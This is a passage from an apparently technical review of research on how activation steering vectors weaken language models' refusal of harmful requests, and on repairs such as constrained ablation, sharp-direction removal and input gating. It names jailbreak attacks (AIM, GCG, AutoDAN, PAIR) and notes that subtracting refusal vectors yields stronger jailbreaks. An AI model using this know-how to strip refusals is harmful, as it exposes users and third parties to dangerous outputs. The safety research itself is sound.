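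Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from more complex interference with nonlinear circuits. Their measurement supports the claim that these features don't work by opposing the single refusal direction, but it doesn't show what they do instead. The appendix also omits the layer at which the team computed the refusal direction. If that layer differs from the features' layer, the measurement could understate the overlap.

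### Several refusal directions

Some loss of refusal may remain after projection because $\hat r$ is only part of the model's refusal mechanism, so $v^{\perp}$ could still overlap with the rest. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation and refer to a refusal "subspace" in their published abstract of July 2026, although they measured one direction in their experiments.

The evidence for more than one direction is good. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They looked for directions that make a model refuse when added and stop it refusing when removed, while leaving its answers to harmless requests alone. They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular basis vectors $b_i$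 with non-negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

The team sampled 256 directions from each cone to check that each direction controlled refusal. It found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions in a cone got weaker as the dimension rose. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller Qwen models did. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reconciles this with the earlier work by treating the averaged direction as one dominant axis within a larger refusal subspace.

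In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training against jailbreaks and fitted a linear map from its activations before training to those after. The directions in which the map changes activations most are the main things the model learned. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. The smaller ones responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as a hypothetical tone or a role-play set-up, rather than to harm as such. Some of these predicted refusal nearly as well as a standard refusal direction, even though their cosine similarity with it was near zero.

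When Pan and colleagues removed one of the smaller directions, the model stopped refusing prompts from one kind of attack but still refused the others. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues found that a vector that made a model comply with one harmful request usually left it refusing most others. If refusing different requests depends on different parts of the refusal mechanism, a vector can disable one part without affecting the rest. However, the extra training on known jailbreaks may have created some of these specialised directions, so an ordinary chat model may have fewer.

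The hypothesis that several directions control refusal explains the results for trait vectors well. Contrastive vectors come from real activations, so one that points away from the dominant refusal direction, $\hat r$, could easily point away from nearby refusal directions too. In that case, as in the table, the cosine with $\hat r$ would predict the loss of refusal, but removing $\hat r$ alone would barely reduce it.

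Extra refusal dimensions do much less to explain why random vectors weaken refusal. A random vector's overlap with a subspace of $k$ dimensions is typically $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the whole space. For five refusal dimensions out of 4,096, the overlap is 0.035, so at a relative strength of 0.75 the vector moves the activation within the refusal subspace by only 2.6% of the activation's norm. An overlap of 0.3 would take a subspace of about 370 dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues say they cannot rule out further refusal regions, but nobody has shown anything close to that number. Either very small shifts are enough for requests that the model only just refuses, or random vectors weaken refusal mostly in some other way.

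SAE features are not random, and Korznikov and colleagues compared them with only one refusal direction, so the harmful features may overlap with other parts of a refusal subspace. However, SAE features broke refusal no more often on average than random vectors did, so any overlap cannot have added much overall.

### Push from later layers

A vector at right angles to every refusal direction at the steered layer may still weaken refusal later in the model. A neuron in a later layer could respond to the steered direction and write a vector that points partly against refusal. Projection would not prevent this, because it leaves the neuron's input almost unchanged. Li and colleagues suggest this as a second reason their repair was incomplete, but they did not test it.

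Wollschläger and colleagues have the most direct evidence that removing one direction can weaken another perpendicular to it. They found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the one obtained by averaging, removed one of the two from the activations, and measured how strongly the other was present at each layer on 128 harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

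The team proposes a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if removing either leaves the presence of the other unchanged at every layer $l$:

$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\!\big(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\!\big(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\lambda}, \mu\big).$$

Here $x$ is the normal activation and $\tilde x_{\mu}$ is the activation when the researchers remove $\mu$ throughout the model. Wollschläger and colleagues added this condition to their search and found several refusal directions that satisfy it. The model therefore has some separate refusal mechanisms and some that interact, and the explanation based on several directions and the one based on later layers can both be true of the same vector.

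These experiments show that later layers can link perpendicular directions. But they removed directions, whereas steering adds a vector, so they don't show how much of the damage from steering arises this way. When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller safety directions and left the dominant one alone, refusal fell and activations shifted along the dominant direction, away from where harmless requests lie. The model refused less without coming to represent the requests as harmless, so a monitor that looked for harmful requests shifting towards the harmless side would have missed the failure.

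Interference from later layers would also explain why steering Llama late in the network does less harm. But this explanation can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to track the refusal component after the steered layer and check that it falls when the model complies.

### General disturbance

The remaining explanation is that any large enough vector disrupts refusal, whatever its direction. This could happen, for example, through dilution by normalisation, as in the invented example given earlier. This explanation easily accounts for the damage from random vectors and the near-zero cosines of the harmful features.

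It makes a sharp prediction about reversed vectors. Write $\Delta(m)$ for the change in attack success at multiplier $m$. The vectors $mv$ and $-mv$ have the same length, so if length were all that mattered, $\Delta(m)$ and $\Delta(-m)$ would be equal. Any effect splits into a part that ignores the sign and a part that flips with it:

$$\Delta(m) = \underbrace{\frac{\Delta(m) + \Delta(-m)}{2}}_{\text{disturbance}} + \underbrace{\frac{\Delta(m) - \Delta(-m)}{2}}_{\text{direction}}.$$

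Reversing the sign of the trait vectors roughly reversed their effect, so general disturbance cannot be the main cause there. But the slope that Li and colleagues used in their regression excludes general disturbance, because subtracting ASR(−1.5) from ASR(1.5) cancels any effect that is the same for both signs. Their high $R^2$ values therefore do not show how much disturbance there was. Their measurements before and after projection include both the disturbance and the effect that reverses with the sign, which may be one more reason why projection achieved less than the correlations would suggest.

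The team argues that steering left general ability intact, which would also count against disturbance, but the evidence is uneven. Qwen 7B's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 43% to 58% depending on the vector, against 46% without steering. Gemma scored 22% throughout, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the test could not have detected a loss of ability. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, each of the four Qwen models scored the same to one decimal place under every reported vector, which is surprising because steering changes a model's activations.

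The two parts are harder to tell apart in the experiments with random vectors, because the unsteered models already refused every request and steering could not raise that rate. If half of all random vectors slightly weakened refusal on a given request and their negatives slightly strengthened it, the measured compliance rate would still be above zero, as it would if disturbance were the cause.

Direction seems to matter even for random vectors, as it did for features of equal length. Korznikov and colleagues combined random vectors that had each succeeded separately and rescaled the result to unit length. In most models, the combined vector was still more harmful than a single random vector. If only length mattered, it would have been no more harmful. The successful vectors must have had something in common, even if it was too weak to detect in any one of them.

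The strength of the disturbance probably sets how often refusal fails overall, because a strong push removes the margin by which the model refuses. The vector's direction probably determines which requests the model stops refusing. This would explain why features and random vectors do the same damage on average, while individual vectors differ so much. The explanation fits the published numbers, but it is a conjecture.

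### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Neither team designed its experiments to choose between these accounts, but three additions would help a great deal. The teams already had everything these additions would need except a refusal subspace of the kind that Wollschläger and colleagues compute.

| If the main cause is | Reversing the vector | Removing its overlap with a whole refusal subspace | Holding the refusal component in later layers at its unsteered value |
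|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal direction | reverses the effect, in proportion to the cosine | helps no more than removing one direction | restores refusal |
| Several directions | reverses the effect, though the cosine with one direction predicts it less well | restores most refusal | restores some refusal |
| Later layers | has no fixed result | helps little | restores refusal |
| General disturbance | leaves the effect the same | helps little | restores little |

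The reversal test requires the least work. For the 1,000 random vectors, it takes another 100,000 answers, collected with each vector's sign flipped. Suppose a vector breaks refusal on 20 requests. If the flipped vector breaks it on about as many, disturbance is the better explanation. If the flipped vector breaks it on almost none, the vector's direction better explains the loss. Running the test on jailbroken requests, which unsteered models sometimes comply with, would also reveal vectors that strengthen refusal.

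The subspace test needs a control that removes the same number of random dimensions, since any removal shortens the vector slightly. The test could also fail only because the subspace is missing some refusal directions. One way around this is to learn which component to remove instead of fixing it in advance.

It matters which cause is responsible because each has a different remedy. Projection helps if the steering direction overlaps with the refusal direction, and projecting out a larger subspace helps if refusal depends on several directions. Damage that arises in later layers requires monitoring or correction after the steered layer. If steering disturbs the model generally, the only such remedy is to steer less strongly or less often.

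### Why models trained differently vary in exposure

Each of these explanations depends on how a particular model implements refusal, so none predicts the same damage in every model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied how training affects that implementation. They took base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, which had no chat training, and taught each to refuse using three methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good answers. The second is supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request is harmful. The third, ORPO, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

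ORPO produced the models most resistant to adversarial prompts. On 2,000 such prompts, attack success in Gemma was 44.2% after plain fine-tuning, 38.6% with added reasoning and 3.4% with ORPO. According to a summary in the paper's appendix, the reasoning method gave the largest reductions, but in the results table ORPO has the lowest rate for every model. ORPO's advantage may partly come from its data, since it used 11,179 safety pairs while the other methods used 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 harmless ones. Gemma with ORPO also refused 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 0.8% for the version trained on reasoning.

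The training methods also produced different refusal directions. In all three model families, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. Even the closer pair had a cosine of only 0.72 in Gemma's late layers, an angle of about 44 degrees. A trait vector with a cosine of −0.3 to one of these directions would be expected to have a cosine of about −0.22 to the other, and could in principle have a positive one. So if overlap with the refusal direction contributes to the loss of refusal, the same trait vector can be more dangerous in one version of a model than in another trained from the same base.

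Nguyen and colleagues then steered along the refusal direction. In Gemma trained with ORPO, pushing away from refusal reduced false refusals from 31.2% to 20.4% with only a marginal rise in attack success. In Llama, pushing along the direction severely damaged general ability. After plain fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy on a set of MMLU questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a strength of 5 and to zero at 10. Gemma's accuracy stayed within a few points at the strengths tested. The team infers that safety and general ability overlap in Llama and are separate in Gemma. However, the team did not scale the strengths to the activation norm, so Llama may have received a relatively larger push.

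The effect of steering also depended on the layer. Nguyen and colleagues compared the layers where activations for harmful and harmless requests differ most with those where swapping activations changes refusal most. In the Gemma model trained on reasoning, steering towards refusal lowered attack success by 18.8 points at the first set of layers and by 5.8 at the second. A vector that accidentally opposes refusal might likewise do more harm at the layers that detect a harmful request than at those that produce the refusal.

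Because these experiments steered along refusal on purpose, they are only indirect evidence about vectors for Portuguese or sycophancy. They cover models of only one size, and the measurements are somewhat unstable, since 7% of harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model. Applying the nine trait vectors of Li and colleagues, along with random vectors, to all nine of these trained models would directly test whether training changes their vulnerability to ordinary steering. Until then, a developer who retrains a model should treat earlier safety tests of its steering vectors as out of date, even if the vectors still produce the intended style or format.

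## Removing the harmful component from a steering vector

When Li and colleagues deleted a trait vector's overlap with the refusal direction, most of the damage to refusal remained. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026), who both worked on that earlier study, let an optimiser choose the direction to delete. Their method, constrained ablation, searches for a direction whose removal restores refusal without losing the intended effect or making the model refuse harmless requests. (They call it CAST, a name it shares with an unrelated method that steers only some inputs.)

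Averaged over several behaviours and attacks, steering raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 7B from 24.5% to 35.0%. Simple projection reduced it only to 33.6%, while constrained ablation reduced it to 15.7%, well below the rate without steering.

### Removing a learned direction

The optimiser starts from a random unit vector $\hat r$ and adjusts it in small steps. At each step it deletes the part of the steering vector $v$ that lies along $\hat r$, then stretches what remains back to the original length:

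$$\tilde v = v - (\hat r \cdot v)\,\hat r, \qquad v^* = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert \tilde v \rVert}\,\tilde v.$$

Here is an example in two dimensions with invented numbers. Suppose that a push along the first axis makes a model more corrigible and a push along the second makes it less likely to refuse. The steering vector is $v = (4, 3)$, which has length 5, so it does its job but also weakens refusal. Simple projection would delete the second coordinate and leave $(4, 0)$. Suppose that constrained ablation instead learns $\hat r = (0.28, 0.96)$, which leans about 16 degrees away from the second axis. Then

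$$\hat r \cdot v = 0.28 \times 4 + 0.96 \times 3 = 4,$$

$$\tilde v = (4, 3) - 4\,(0.28, 0.96) = (2.88, -0.84), \qquad v^* = \tfrac{5}{3}\,\tilde v = (4.8, -1.4).$$

The repaired vector pushes harder towards corrigibility than the original, and it now makes the model more likely to refuse. A real model has thousands of axes, none labelled "refusal", so the optimiser has to find the best $\hat r$ from the model's outputs.

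### The safety loss and the two limits

An optimiser cannot compute gradients through a judge model's verdict, so Li and Kasneci use a stand-in, the probabilities of a few tokens that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The list $R$ has 17 tokens for the Qwen models and 10 for Llama. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the probabilities that two versions of the model give to token $t$. The refusal-token divergence between the versions is

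$$D_R = \sum_{t \in R} p_t\,\big(\ln p_t - \ln q_t\big).$$

In the safety loss, $p$ comes from the unsteered model and $q$ from the model steered with $v^*$. Suppose the list has a single token, which the unsteered model gives a probability of 0.8. If steering halves that to 0.4, the divergence is $0.8 \ln 2 \approx 0.55$. If steering raises it to 0.9, the divergence is about −0.09, so strengthening refusal lowers the loss. Halving a probability of 0.05 gives a divergence of only 0.03, so the loss mostly protects refusals the model was already likely to give. The loss is averaged over harmful prompts and over the first four tokens of the unsteered model's answer.

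An optimiser with only this loss could find a vector that makes the model refuse everything, so the method adds two limits:

- **Lost effect.** The team records 16-token answers from the model under the original vector, on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour. The effect loss is the KL divergence between the repaired and original vectors' predictions along those answers, over the whole vocabulary. It must stay below a tolerance $\varepsilon_e$, which is 0.003 for the Qwen models and 0.005 for Llama.
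- **False refusals.** On harmless prompts, the team computes $D_R$ with the two models swapped, so that it is positive when the repaired vector makes refusal tokens more likely. The tolerance $\varepsilon_f$ is zero.

Both limits apply to averages over the training prompts. The model can therefore still start refusing particular harmless requests.

The full problem combines the three losses:

$$\min_{\hat r}\; \max_{\lambda_e,\, \lambda_f \ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \lambda_e\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{effect}} - \varepsilon_e) + \lambda_f\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{frr}} - \varepsilon_f).$$

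The multipliers $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_f$ act as prices for breaking the limits. After each adjustment of $\hat r$ (the primal step), the algorithm updates the prices (the dual step):

$$\lambda_e \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_e + \eta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{effect}} - \varepsilon_e)\big),$$

and likewise for $\lambda_f$. For Qwen2.5 7B, $\lambda_e$ starts at 0.4 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.25. If the effect loss were 0.013, the price would rise by $0.25 \times 0.010$ to 0.4025, and the next step would put slightly more weight on keeping the effect. When the loss is under its limit, the price falls and the optimiser can concentrate on safety. This saves the developer from choosing a fixed weight for each loss, but the problem is nonconvex, so the algorithm may settle on a direction that isn't the best one or that slightly exceeds a limit.

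### Three models and seven attack conditions

Li and Kasneci tested Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. They built contrastive vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness (here, a model's confidence in its abilities with text). They chose these traits because they are the easiest to steer, so the results may not carry over to vectors with weaker or less consistent effects.

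The training data consists of 1,844 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 800 or 900 prompts for each behaviour. Each harmful prompt appears either unchanged or in one of three jailbreak templates: prefix injection, refusal suppression and AIM, which asks the model to play a persona. The team tested on JailbreakBench requests in the same four conditions and added three attacks absent from the training data: PAIR, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to a request, and AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts.

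Goyal and Daumé had found that including refusals of harmful requests in a vector's training data did not reliably protect it under jailbreaks. The results here may be better partly because the training data included jailbreak templates.

The table gives attack success rates at a multiplier of 1. Each average covers 21 combinations of three behaviours and seven conditions, and "worst" is the highest rate for any single combination.

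| | Qwen2.5 7B, average | worst | Qwen2.5 14B, average | worst | Llama 3.1 8B, average | worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 43.5% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 63.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Simple projection | 33.6% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 35.9% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| Constrained ablation | 15.7% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

Simple projection undid a little under half of the average increase on the larger Qwen model and about 15% on the other two models. Constrained ablation brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and came within a percentage point of the unsteered rate on Llama.

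The improvement also held for the unseen attacks. On Qwen2.5 14B, the original vectors raised AutoDAN's success rate by 36.7 points on average, and the repaired ones raised it by 2.5. However, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all search for prompts that work on a particular target, and the paper doesn't say whether the team reran those searches against each repaired model. If it reused prompts from another target, a determined attacker could succeed more often than these figures show.

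With the harmful component removed, Llama's failure rate averages 2.3%, but it reaches 8.3% in the worst case, refusal suppression with the corrigibility vector. In that condition, the original vector had raised the rate from 4.7% without steering to 51.2%, so the repair removed over 90% of the increase. The remaining rate is still nearly double the rate without steering.

### Stronger steering and the claimed maximum

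Li and Kasneci trained $\hat r$ at small multipliers, ±0.5 for two of the models and ±0.25 for Qwen2.5 14B. They reason that a model responds roughly linearly to weak steering, which makes the harmful component easier to isolate. They then tested multipliers up to ±1.5, three to six times the training values.

They report that across "all 108 configurations" the repaired vectors kept the attack success rate within 5 points of the unsteered rate, with a maximum increase of 4.6 points, and that in more than two-thirds of cases the repaired vector made the model safer than it was unsteered. The tables support a weaker claim. Three models, six multipliers and seven conditions make 126 configurations, and each entry is an average over three behaviours, which hides a much larger increase for one of them. The 4.6-point maximum comes from Llama under prefix injection at a multiplier of 1.5, where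 attack success rose by 0.4 points for self-awareness, 0.8 for power-seeking and 12.5 for corrigibility. At the same multiplier, the repaired corrigibility vector raised attack success by 7.1 points on plain requests, with no jailbreak. The repair still helped considerably, since the original vector had raised it by 43.7 points.

Of the 126 entries, 71 (56%) are below the unsteered rate, meaning the model was safer than it was without steering. Most of these are at negative multipliers, where the developer subtracts the vector. At those multipliers, the original vectors usually made the Qwen models safer anyway. At positive multipliers, 21 of 63 entries are below the unsteered rate, and none of those 21 is from Llama.

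The repair works least well on Llama at a multiplier of 1.5. This is unsurprising, because the argument for training at small multipliers is that higher-order effects are negligible there, and those effects grow with the multiplier. A developer who wants strong steering would do better to train the repair at the strength they plan to use, though nobody has published a test of this.

### What the repair costs

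To measure the intended effect, Li and Kasneci had GPT-4o score answers from 0 to 10 for the target behaviour, then divided the change in score under the repaired vector by the change under the original. On average, the repaired vectors produced 104.9% of the original effect in Qwen2.5 7B, 112.6% in Llama and 87.6% in Qwen2.5 14B. In the 14B model with positive steering, which is how a developer would normally use a vector, they produced only about 75%.

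Ratios above 100% are plausible, because stretching the vector back to its original length can strengthen what is left, as in the two-dimensional example. They can also mislead when the original effect is small. In an additional test on Qwen2.5 7B, the original sycophancy vector changed the behaviour score by only 0.047 and the repaired one by 0.226, so it makes little sense to say the repair "preserved" the effect. Despite its small effect on sycophancy, the original vector had raised attack success by 10.6 points.

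A better example from the same set of tests is a vector for shorter answers, which has an obvious use and no apparent connection to refusal. It shortened answers but also raised attack success by 8.0 points. After the repair, attack success fell to 12.3 points below the unsteered rate, and answers stayed just as short.

False refusals barely changed on 100 everyday requests from Alpaca. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the repaired vectors raised the rate by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. At a multiplier of 1, the original vectors reduced Llama's false refusals by 2.4 to 5.6 points, but most of that benefit disappeared with the repaired ones. For self-awareness, the reduction shrank from 4.4 points to 0.2.

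Xiong and colleagues designed their compliance vectors to reduce refusals. Constrained ablation of these vectors would have to preserve the model's new willingness to answer harmless requests while reversing it for harmful ones. This separation is much harder than the one between refusal and short answers, and Li and Kasneci did not attempt it.

The method also does not repair other kinds of damage. At a multiplier of 1, the original vectors lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the repaired vectors lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2. None of the three loss functions covers mathematics, so the optimisation did not target it.

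### Is the harmful part separable?

Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety from steering is separable from its useful effect and comes largely from a removable component of the vector. Their best evidence is a test of how much safety the model regains for each bit of steering effect lost. They repaired the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5 14B with three tolerances $\varepsilon_e$. All figures are changes from the unsteered model.

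| | Attack success (points) | Intended effect (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +9.85 | +1.64 |
| Tolerance 0.001 | −2.74 | +1.52 |
| Tolerance 0.005 | −3.36 | +0.98 |
| Tolerance 0.01 | −4.00 | +0.65 |

The strictest tolerance lowered attack success by 12.6 points and lost only 7% of the steering effect. The loosest lowered it by only 1.3 points more but lost 60% of the effect. This suggests that the loss of a quarter of the effect in this model, at a tolerance of 0.003, was partly due to the choice of tolerance, and that a developer could keep more of the effect by accepting slightly less safety.

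Removing the limits altogether gives a very different picture. These results are for Llama's corrigibility vector at a multiplier of 1, again as changes from the unsteered model:

| | Attack success (points) | Intended effect (0–10 scale) | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.35 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Both limits | +1.57 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No false-refusal limit | +0.21 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
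| No effect limit | −0.67 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.70 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

With neither limit, the optimiser found a vector that made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests and made it much less corrigible than without steering. This was the worst of the vectors, but comparing them by attack success alone would favour it. Its attack success was only 2.3 points lower than with both limits, partly because Llama's unsteered rate of 1.5% left almost no room for a further fall.

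It seems odd that deleting part of a corrigibility vector can produce a vector that makes a model refuse harmless requests. The geometry explains it. Take any unit vector $u$ that lies less than 90 degrees from $v$, and choose

$$\hat r = \frac{v - (u \cdot v)\,u}{\lVert v - (u \cdot v)\,u \rVert}.$$

Removing $\hat r$ from $v$ leaves exactly $(u \cdot v)\,u$, and rescaling this gives a vector of the original length pointing along $u$. The optimiser can therefore turn $v$ into any vector of the same length within 90 degrees of it by choosing which direction to remove. This is closer to training a new steering vector, starting from the old one and constrained by the two limits, than to removing a single component.

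On the Qwen models, the repaired vectors lowered the attack success rate well below its unsteered level, which weakens the claim that the original vector contains a distinct harmful component. If the method only removed something harmful, the rate should return to its unsteered level, so the repaired vectors must be pushing towards refusal on some requests. A useful control would be to add a small amount of the refusal direction to $v$, tune the amount under the same two limits, and see whether that works just as well, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't report the angle between $v$ and $v^*$, which would help because a small angle would mean that the repair was minor.

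Li and Kasneci tested whether removing several directions would work better than removing one. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5 7B, removing 1, 2, 4 and 8 directions left attack success 6.8, 8.7, 6.8 and 6.0 points below the unsteered rate. The intended effect was strongest with one direction removed (+1.11, against +1.10 for the original vector) and weakest with two (+0.49). Results were similar for the vector that shortens answers, though there removing one direction lowered attack success the most.

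They take this as a sign that a single direction captures the harmful component. But a projection that removes two, four or eight directions can reach the same set of vectors as one that removes a single direction, because the extra directions can be at right angles to $v$ and remove nothing from it. The differences between ranks must come from how training went, or from chance. (The average increase for Llama's original corrigibility vector is 18.35 points in one of the paper's tables and works out at 21.3 in another, a difference of about three points for the same vector.) The comparison supports using one direction in practice, but it doesn't show how many directions refusal depends on, and it doesn't conflict with the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

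There is therefore much stronger evidence that the harm can be reduced than that it can be separated from the vector's intended effect. For these vectors, a nearby vector has almost the same effect and does far less harm.

### A new optimisation for every vector

If the harm always came from the same direction, a developer could learn $\hat r$ once and remove it from every vector. The learned directions overlap, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84 for pairs of behaviours in the same model. Li and Kasneci tested whether this overlap is enough by averaging the three directions learned for Qwen2.5 7B and removing the average from the sycophancy vector, which had not been used to learn them. Attack success fell from 10.6 points above the unsteered rate to 4.7 points above it. A repair trained on the sycophancy vector itself lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

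Each repair took about 90 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor for the smaller models and two hours for Qwen2.5 14B. That is manageable for a developer with one vector to deploy, but at 90 minutes each, repairing the 1,000 SAE features that Korznikov and colleagues tested would take about 62 days on a single processor.

Nobody has shown that the method works on SAE features. The algorithm doesn't require a contrastive vector, but it does need prompts on which the vector has a clear effect, and many SAE features steer poorly. SAE features are also attractive partly because they have labels, and the repair would make those labels less reliable. The repaired version of a feature labelled "Portuguese" would be a different direction, and the label would describe it only as well as the effect limit had preserved the feature's behaviour.

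The other limits are familiar from earlier experiments. The models are open-weight and have at most 14 billion parameters. The safety loss is computed only on the first four tokens of an answer, so it could miss cases where a steered model opens with a refusal and then helps anyway, although the tests would catch these because they evaluate the answer itself. The team also repaired and tested each vector only on its own. A low attack success rate on 100 requests does not guarantee that a model will refuse other harmful requests or resist other kinds of attack.

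No independent replication of Li and Kasneci's *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) seems to have appeared by early October 2026. A version of the study went to a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, rather than to the main programme. The code is public, so other teams could check the results fairly quickly.

### Other ways to clean a vector

Several other groups have started splitting steering vectors into parts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small SAE on thousands of individual activation differences instead of averaging them straight away. The team then steers the model with each resulting direction and asks a language model to describe the change. Some parts of an "unsafe" vector, built from the difference between very unsafe and safe answers, concerned refusing requests, and removing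 those parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. This is independent evidence that contrastive vectors are mixtures. The method also produces parts with readable descriptions, which constrained ablation doesn't. But the team did not test whether removing unwanted parts makes steering safer.

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses a projection to remove the part of a vector that disturbs the model's attention. The projection hardly shortens the vectors and keeps over 95% of their steering effect. It repairs a different fault from the loss of refusal, and might help with refusal only if disturbed attention is one of the reasons refusal fails.

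The closest rival to constrained ablation is from Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They look for directions in which a small change to the steering vector has a large and erratic effect on the output. To find them, they choose a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as the "I" that opens "I can't help with that", and define a loss $L(v)$ that is low when the steered model is likely to start with it. The matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $v$ measures curvature, and its leading eigenvectors $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the "sharp" directions. The repair removes them:

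$$v_{\text{cleaned}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (e_i \cdot v)\, e_i, \qquad k = 15.$$

The removed part makes up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the original. This method is therefore a much more convincing example of removing a small component than constrained ablation. It's also faster, taking under two minutes per layer, because it needs 12 prompts and no training loop.

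Azizi and colleagues built contrastive vectors that were supposed to make models refuse harmful requests more often. On Qwen2.5 7B, the vectors instead lowered the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. With the sharp part removed, they raised it to between 88% and 98%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate was 62% without steering, between 24% and 52% with the original vectors, and at least 74% with the sharp part removed.

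These experiments had a different aim from Li and Kasneci's, though. The vectors were meant to strengthen refusal but worked badly, and the repair made them work as intended. Azizi and colleagues also cleaned vectors for positive sentiment and for disagreeing with users' misconceptions, but they did not measure whether those vectors made models answer harmful requests. Each result is based on 50 answers, and refusal was measured mainly by keyword matching. For a third model, Mistral 7B, keyword matching gave an unsteered refusal rate of 12%, while a language-model judge gave 52%.

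This kind of cleaning may also make some vectors more dangerous. When the team subtracted the refusal vectors to weaken refusal, the cleaned version worked better than the original. Qwen failed to refuse 80% of harmful requests with the cleaned vector and 68% with the original, and for Llama the figures were 40% and 33%. Removing the erratic part makes a vector better at whatever it does, and the method has no specific protection for refusal, so a developer who cleaned a compliance vector this way could easily end up with a more effective jailbreak.

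## Limiting which inputs are steered and how far

With constrained ablation, a developer changes the steering vector but still adds it to every prompt. The developer could instead keep the original vector and restrict its use. Researchers have tried three restrictions: a gate that selects which inputs to steer, a transformation that barely moves chosen activations, and a limit that applies only when an activation falls below a threshold.

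Most of this work aims to make models refuse more harmful requests without making them less useful. A developer who adds a JSON vector has the opposite problem, because the vector is useful and refusal is what needs protecting. The same mistake therefore has different consequences:

| Mistake | The vector induces refusal | The vector adds a useful trait |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a harmless request as harmful | the model refuses it | the answer lacks the trait |
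| Treating a harmful request as harmless | the model is as safe as before | the vector may weaken refusal |

A safety method is still useful if it misses some harmful requests, because each one it catches is an improvement. But a developer trying to preserve a model's refusals risks losing one whenever a harmful request is missed.

### A gate on the input

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors. The steering vector $v$ makes the model refuse, and a condition vector $c$ represents a kind of prompt. To build $c$ for harmful prompts, the team recorded activations on 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless instructions from Alpaca, then took the direction along which they vary most. The rule is

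$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between $h$ and its projection onto $c$. Leaving out a squashing function that the team applies in practice, this works out as

$$s = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert}.$$

A search picks the layer and threshold $\theta$ that best separate the two sets of prompts, and whether to steer when $s$ is above or below $\theta$. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, the gate checks layer 7 and steers when $s$ is below 0.048.

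On new prompts, the gate raised Hermes's refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. But the harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, which had also supplied the harmless examples for $c$. When Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried conditional steering on maths problems in *AlphaSteer*, accuracy fell to zero in all three of their models. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems scored on the harmful side of the threshold. This is a risk with any gate that turns steering on when similarity is low, since a prompt can score low just because it is unlike the harmless examples.

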